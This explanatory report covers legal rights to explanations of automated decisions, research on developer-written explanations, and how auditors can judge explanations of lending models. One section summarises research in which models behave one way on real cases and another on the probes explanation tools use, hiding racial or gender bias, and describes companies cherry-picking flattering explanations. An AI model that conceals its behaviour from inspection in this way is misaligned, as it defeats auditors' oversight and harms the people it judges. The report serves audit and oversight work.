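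In the first, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a lender refused a person a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The person asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the Court ruled otherwise, neither company might have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA hadn't made it and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

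At the invented bank, the outside credit score would probably not qualify, because it was one input among several and did not cause the refusal. The bank's own predicted risk is more likely to qualify, because a fixed rule turns it into a refusal and a reviewer who signs without opening the file adds nothing to the decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her as a poor credit risk. As BEUC recounts, she asked for an explanation, and the company behind the assessment refused, partly to protect its trade secrets. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the "procedure and principles" the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed list of every step in the calculation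 would be enough. If a company claims some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The Court also suggested that a company could meet this duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can describe the effect of different data without revealing that the original data was false, as the 2,180 letter did. The ruling offers some protection against this, because the person must also be able to understand which of their data the company used.

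For the refused applicant, the most useful rights in the GDPR are the simpler ones to see and correct personal data. Article 15 also lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, whether or not the decision was automated, and Article 16 lets them have mistakes corrected. The recorded income of 420 is personal data, so the applicant could ask for it, see the error and demand a correction without any explanation of the model. But a letter that mentions only insufficient income gives them little reason to ask.

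### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. *Article 86*, in the current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that a *deployer*, the organisation using an AI system, bases on the system's output. The system must be one of the high-risk kinds listed in an annex to the Act, other than those for critical infrastructure. The listed uses include assessing creditworthiness, according to the law firm COBALT. The decision must also significantly affect the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

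The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This is closer to a system-level explanation than anything in the GDPR, because it includes what the organisation did with the output. At the bank, it would presumably cover the model, the 10% rule and the reviewer's signature. The text doesn't specify whether the main elements include the recorded income. BEUC interprets it to mean that an explanation should include the specific data used, but BEUC is a campaigning organisation.

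Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR gives that right. But "to the extent" could also mean that Article 86 still covers whatever the GDPR leaves out. If BEUC is right, an applicant refused by a fully automated system might be entitled to less information about the bank's procedure than one whose case a reviewer had actually considered.

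The date the right takes effect is also unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed many duties for high-risk systems. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems like the bank's are in the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

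It is uncertain whether Article 86 covers a bank's system, for two reasons. First, the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that no system yet qualifies. Second, the Omnibus amended a provision on systems already in use, so that the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that predate the new deadline only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. A private bank might conclude that Article 86 won't cover its existing system even after December 2027. The Omnibus doesn't mention Article 86, so a court or the Commission will have to resolve this. Until then, a cautious bank would answer requests, and an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

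These laws ask for different kinds of account:

| Rule | What the company has to explain | Would the applicant see the 420? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | The decision, through its principal reasons | Not necessarily |
| GDPR Article 15, logic involved | The automated procedure, as applied to this person's data | Probably, on request |
| GDPR Article 15, copy of data | Nothing, but it must hand over the data | Yes, on request |
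| GDPR Article 22 | Nothing in its binding text, but the person can demand human review | Only if the review uncovers it |
| AI Act Article 86 | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the whole decision | Perhaps, on request |

None of them requires an explanation of how the model works internally. A French law of 2016 comes closer to requiring the letter with the recorded income. When a public body uses an algorithm to make a decision about someone, that person can ask how much the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where the data came from. The law doesn't cover private banks.

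### Developers who wrote explanations under a policy

Even a well-drafted law depends on someone who can write a clear explanation. BEUC wants official guidelines on Article 86. In Austria, the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center (2025) has written manuals on the article for the ministry responsible for consumer protection, including one that advises businesses on answering requests. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether similar written guidance improves the explanations that developers produce.

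The 194 participants were students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning. Most had some data science experience from internships, research or jobs, and 29% had worked in industry as data scientists or software engineers. They received a dataset and a trained model for a hypothetical device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Each participant had to explain both the device in general, as in a handbook, and an individual diagnosis. The researchers designed the task to take about eight hours, after several hours of teaching on explanation methods.

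In the first experiment, 124 participants each received one of six versions of a policy at random. Half of the versions used a single sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which calls for plain-language documentation and clear explanations of outcomes. The others added a detailed list of requirements, such as describing the system's limitations and the personal data behind each decision. Some versions said the policy was meant to help people work effectively with AI, some said it was meant to preserve people's dignity, and some gave no purpose. Participants assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades.

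The differences between the versions had little effect. Participants often reported the model's accuracy whether or not their policy asked for it, and rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although every version required this. The stated purpose made no detectable difference. With only 17 to 26 people per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the explanations were poor under every version. Participants also often claimed to have met requirements they had plainly not met.

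In the second experiment, 70 participants from the next semester all received the detailed requirements, and their grades depended on meeting them. Compliance rose for most requirements, but the explanations hardly became easier to understand. Across both experiments, Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the solutions would probably be incomprehensible to readers who don't know machine learning. Many gave patients a picture with highlighted regions without explaining what the highlighting meant. About a fifth of the explanations for patients used unexplained medical terms such as "microaneurysms". A few explanations would have been incomprehensible even to an expert, including one that printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Only four of the explanations for patients met the policy's required reading level, that of a 13- or 14-year-old.

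Two-thirds of the solutions described the model without considering how anyone would use its output. Enforcement helped, especially with the handbooks. Only 24% of the handbooks in the second experiment had this fault, perhaps because the graded requirements included limitations and ways to report harm, which participants couldn't cover by describing the model alone. The fault remained in 79% of the explanations for patients, which typically left out what the result meant for the patient and what to do next.

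The second experiment is weaker evidence about enforcement than a randomised comparison would be, because its participants came from a different class and were told who their readers were, while those in the first experiment decided for themselves. The researchers judged all the explanations themselves, without testing them on nurses or patients. Developers in a company might have doctors to consult, but these participants had just studied explanation methods, which many working developers have not.

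The clinicians Nahar and colleagues spoke to preferred much shorter explanations than even the best participants wrote. By the norms of clinical communication, a patient would get the result, the personal data behind it, the next step, and a contact for questions or doubts about accuracy. The letter with the recorded income follows almost the same outline. Yet even when grades depended on it, only 20% of participants reported the personal data used in the decision, which a patient or loan applicant would need to catch a mistake.

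The researchers recommend that policymakers suggest specific techniques, such as interviewing intended readers and running experiments to see whether an explanation works. The bank could test its refusal letters as it would any other diagnostic, by giving volunteers a payslip and a letter, planting an error in the recorded income for half of them, and counting how many in each group report a mistake. These counts would give each letter a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

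## Judging explanations offered to an auditor or regulator

An applicant can check a refusal letter against their own payslip, but an auditor has to judge thousands of decisions, usually from material the bank has chosen and written. A misleading explanation wastes a bank engineer's time by sending them to look in the wrong place, but it may help the bank win a regulator's approval for a faulty system.

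*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls the engineer's situation *cooperative*, because the explanation's producer and recipient want the same thing. It calls a situation *adversarial* when their interests conflict. This conflict matters even if the bank is honest, because when two explanations both seem reasonable, its staff will tend to submit the one that raises fewer questions.

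### A biased model with innocent-looking explanations

LIME and SHAP run the model on many altered versions of a case, and these often look unlike any real case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a company could exploit this. They built models that applied a biased rule to cases that looked real and a harmless rule to cases that looked artificial. Real people would get biased decisions, while the explanation methods would mostly measure the harmless rule.

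The researchers tested the disguise on data about criminal defendants, American communities and German loan applicants. The biased rule used only race for the first two and only gender for the loan applicants. When the harmless rule used a single input, LIME ranked that input first for every test case about defendants and communities, and for 91% of the loan applicants. The disguise removed race or gender from first place in SHAP's ranking for 84% to 100% of cases when the harmless rule used one input, but for only 67% to 71% when it used two. SHAP's shares must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread them over several inputs.

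Hiding the bias from SHAP also reduced the bias. The models built to fool LIME matched the biased rule's decisions on every test case, but those built to fool SHAP matched them on only 75% to 91%, presumably because they misclassified some real cases as artificial.

These were laboratory models, and their bias was so crude that comparing their decisions for men and women would have exposed it at once. Still, the experiment shows that an explanation with no sign of bias doesn't by itself prove that a model is unbiased.

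### Choosing among reasonable explanations

A company can influence an explanation without disguising anything. Bordt and colleagues point out that it usually controls the explanation method and its settings, the model, and the reference data. They illustrate the effects of these choices on small public datasets.

One model of German credit risk had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant, so a bank using it could choose which to give a refused customer. Two models that predicted the progress of diabetes agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet for a patient on whom they agreed, SHAP could divide the credit among the input features quite differently. A company could therefore train several models of similar accuracy and keep the one whose explanations look best, and an auditor would struggle to object because nothing would be wrong with the model itself.

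In another example, the researchers trained one model to recognise breast tumours, with 96% accuracy, and another of the same kind on random labels, which had 36% accuracy. The SHAP charts for the two models were hard to tell apart, which should worry anyone who receives only charts.

Some explanations differ only because they answer different questions, as Shapley values with different baselines do. A regulator who specifies the question, including the baseline, can show that some answers are wrong, although the company still chooses the model. So Bordt and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that, since a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, an auditor can't show that the company's explanation is the wrong one.

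### Fixed methods, direct access and readable models

A regulator could prescribe the method, its settings and the baseline in advance. This would stop a company from trying ten methods and submitting the most flattering result, but a company that knows the method can build a model to suit it. Slack and colleagues found that models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. A safer procedure would therefore be for the company to hand over the finished model before the auditor picks the method and baseline.

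Researchers are also trying to repair the methods. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the disguise described above. An auditor would want any such defence tested against people who know about it and try to get round it.

Bordt and colleagues think that auditors should rely on direct access instead. An auditor must be able to run the model on chosen cases to check that an explanation has anything to do with it. With that access, the auditor can test the decisions for discrimination on their own data and ignore the company's explanations. This argument is persuasive for explanations that the company supplies, but an explanation method that the auditor runs can still suggest what to test, as the heat maps did with the lettering on the COVID-19 X-rays. Bordt and colleagues accept that an auditor's tests may resemble explanation methods, and object only to letting the company design them.

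However, direct access to the *model* would not reveal the misread payslip. To find that fault, the auditor has to enter the payslip at the start of the system and trace the figure through it.

The strictest response is to require a model that people can read. Bordt and colleagues say this is the only solution for a society unwilling to leave the company any discretion. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but know of no research that has tested this where the parties' interests conflict. Slack and colleagues cite work showing that bias is hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, because one input can stand in for another. For instance, a lender could leave out race but use a postcode that largely reveals it.

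### The limits of a short explanation

If an AI system performs well in a complex environment, a regulator can't get an explanation of it that is both understandable and completely faithful, as Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. An explanation is completely faithful if a reader could use it to calculate how likely the AI is to give each possible output for any input. Since "understandable" is hard to define mathematically, they use length instead, because nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read.

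Their result is an inequality:

$$\text{length of explanation} + \mathbb{E}[\text{log perplexity}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[C(Y \mid X)] - \text{small terms}$$

Here *X* is an input, *Y* is the correct output, and 𝔼 is an average over many cases. *C(Y | X)* is the length of the shortest computer program that produces *Y* from *X*. Log perplexity is low when the AI gives a high probability to the correct outputs.

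Anyone with a completely faithful explanation of a good AI could use it to store the correct outputs compactly, as in file compression. If no short program can produce those outputs, the explanation can't be short either.

We can learn very little about the bank's model from the inequality. The correct output is "repaid" or "defaulted", which takes one bit to write down, and *C(Y | X)* can't be much greater than the length of the output. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short and completely faithful explanation of such a model, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists. It is more restrictive for a language model that writes long documents.

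Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should design rules on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete, and that researchers should aim to explain only the parts that matter for the application. But if the company decides which parts matter, it may leave out the fault. A rule could instead let the auditor ask specific questions, such as where the income of 420 came from. A short answer to that question can be entirely true, so the company cannot use the theorem to excuse a false one.

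### What supervisors and standards ask for

Financial supervisors have thought about this longer than most, because banks used statistical models well before machine learning became common. In *Managing explanations*, written for the Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors around the world, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed the existing rules (the views are their own). They define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. Only a few national authorities had guidelines on managing model risk, and only a couple of those guidelines mentioned explainability by name. Most required it indirectly, for example by asking independent reviewers to confirm that a model's logic was sound.

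Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn, citing Bordt and colleagues among others, that post-hoc explanations can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. They suggest that supervisors require several explanation methods for complex models, set higher standards for riskier uses, and make developers show how much a complex model improves on a simpler one.

Their boldest suggestion is a waiver that would let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard, if it performs clearly better than simpler models. The bank would also have to add safeguards, such as repeated stability tests, tighter control of data, human oversight and automatic cut-offs. Some of these safeguards could catch faults that no explanation of the model would. But human oversight is a doubtful substitute for an explanation, given how badly the clinicians in the *JAMA* trial did with biased predictions.

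Models from outside companies pose a particular difficulty. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a third-party model that a bank doesn't fully understand as unfit for use. The invented bank might have to give up its outside credit score under that rule.

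On 17 April 2026, three federal bank regulators replaced the American guidance discussed in the review. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as risk-based. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the withdrawn documents, which include the main guidance of 2011, a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, and a booklet from the Comptroller's Handbook. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the 2021 edition of that booklet called for a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use.

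The new guidance is mainly for banks with assets above $30 billion. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, as saying "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The consultancy KPMG adds that regulators can still criticize a bank if its poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

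The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. If a large American bank used a team of AI agents to process loans, the guidance would cover the model that predicts defaults but not an agent that misread a payslip. The regulators plan to ask for information about such systems.

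Two further documents apply beyond banking. ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, a technical specification from the main international standards bodies, matches explanation methods to the aims of different groups over a system's life. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically. The Omnibus postponed both articles until 2 December 2027 for systems like the bank's, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

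| Document | What it covers | Binding? | Could it expose the misread payslip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Mainly the model, with some safeguards around it | No | Perhaps, through tighter control of data |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Models and systems | No | Only if the bank chose to explain the data feed |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | Models, except generative and agentic AI | No | Only if the bank's checks included the incomes it fed to the model |
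| AI Act, Article 13 | The AI system's output and instructions for its use | From December 2027 | Unlikely, if the "AI system" begins at the bank's model |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Events during the AI system's operation | From December 2027 | Yes, if the log includes the income and its source |

The Act's wording covers systems, but what it calls an "AI system" may not include the whole process that produced the refusal. A developer who supplies only the default model could argue that the payslip software belongs to someone else.

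### Formalities and working records

Evidence on how firms treat such duties comes from small interview studies. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German, for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* Four of the 14 said law or regulation required explainability in their current work. Their responses included SHAP values, plots and performance figures. One of the four used metrics and explanations to convince people that the model was effective, a purpose poorly suited to an audit.

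Half of the 14 people complained that there was no standard approach, so they had to decide case by case. Three described explanations as a debugging tool. One of them had also cited the law, so the same person can use explanations both to debug a model and to comply with the law. Nine worried about security or privacy. One feared that explaining a car-insurance fraud detector would teach fraudsters how to beat it. That risk is a better reason to withhold details from the public than from an auditor, who can read them in confidence.

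The researchers recruited participants, none of whom worked at a bank, through their own contacts and referrals. They asked about explainability in general and held the interviews before any of the AI Act's high-risk duties applied. In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) asked eight experts about the Act itself. The experts found its requirements vague and wanted rules for particular fields. Dhaini and colleagues add that the Act requires people to be able to interpret outputs but gives no technical guidance on how to achieve this. Neither study examined what companies submit to regulators or counted how often an explanation had led to a repair.

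These findings fit the view that compliance explanations are a formality. If a duty is vague and nobody has agreed on a method, a company can satisfy it with almost any chart. Edwards and Veale warned in 2017 that a right to an explanation might create a "transparency fallacy", and Bordt and colleagues likewise fear that documentation could make a system look objective without doing anything useful.

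The opposite view is that these duties make companies keep records that engineers would otherwise lack. Storing every input, its source and the version of each component costs money, and the records help only when something goes wrong. The agent that investigated the TraceElephant failures, for example, found far fewer of the faulty steps when its records were less complete. A company that has properly met a logging duty can replay a bad case, whatever its reasons for keeping the log.

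Each view is right about a different kind of document. A company can shape an explanation it writes for a submission, but it has much less opportunity to shape a log its software recorded at the time of the decision, before anyone complained. A duty to keep logs is therefore likely to help diagnosis more than a duty to explain, provided the logs contain the right information. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, so a bank could record the predicted risk and the decision but leave out the payslip. The Act generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, but banks keep theirs under financial rules. Six months would be far too short for a lender that waits two years to learn who repaid.

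### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor can use four questions to tell a working diagnostic from a formality:

1. Has the company tested the explanation method on planted faults?
2. Can the auditor choose the cases and replay them?
3. Has the company kept the data and the version of each component behind every decision?
4. Has an explanation ever led to a change in the system?

Suppose two banks have both used the lending system with the faulty payslip software. Bank A submits 80 pages containing Shapley values for 20 applications the bank selected, a chart showing income as the most important input, and a statement that experts found the explanations reasonable. Bank B submits 12 pages and gives the auditor access to its logs and to a test copy of the whole system.

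| Question | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | No test. The bank says that SHAP is widely used and has a strong mathematical basis. | The bank removed a zero from 50 of 1,000 checked incomes. Its procedure blamed the payslip software for 46 of the 50, and for 19 of the other 950. |
| Choice and replay | The auditor can read the 20 examples but can't run anything. | The auditor picked 80 past applications. Replay gave the original decision for 78. |
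| Data and versions | The bank keeps the current model and each final decision. | The bank keeps the payslips, every intermediate value and all component versions. The outside credit score was missing for the two failed replays. |
| Resulting change | None on record. | The bank traced a complaint to the payslip software and repaired it. Wrong decisions fell from 12 to 7 in the same 100 past applications. |

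Bank A's submission is poor because it would look the same whether or not the payslip software was losing zeros. Everything in it could still be accurate, and the model does rely on income, as experts would expect.

Bank B's test with planted faults gives a detection rate of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only for lost zeros. The auditor should plant a different fault without warning, such as an out-of-date credit score or payslips swapped between two applicants, and see whether the procedure finds it. The two failed replays count against the bank's record-keeping. They also make the rest of the submission more believable, because a bank that chose its own examples would probably have left them out.

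The replay of past decisions chosen by the auditor is the hardest part for a company to stage, since it can't prepare every decision for inspection. The record of changes is easier to misread. A company may present a trivial adjustment as a repair, so the auditor should ask for results from before and after the change. A company with no changes to report may have a sound system. If so, it should be able to say which faults it looked for and how.

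If Bank A offers more charts, the auditor should decline, choose 20 refused applicants, and ask for their payslips and the incomes the model received for them. Comparing the two sets of figures will take a few minutes. If the bank can't produce the incomes, the auditor has found a fault in its records.
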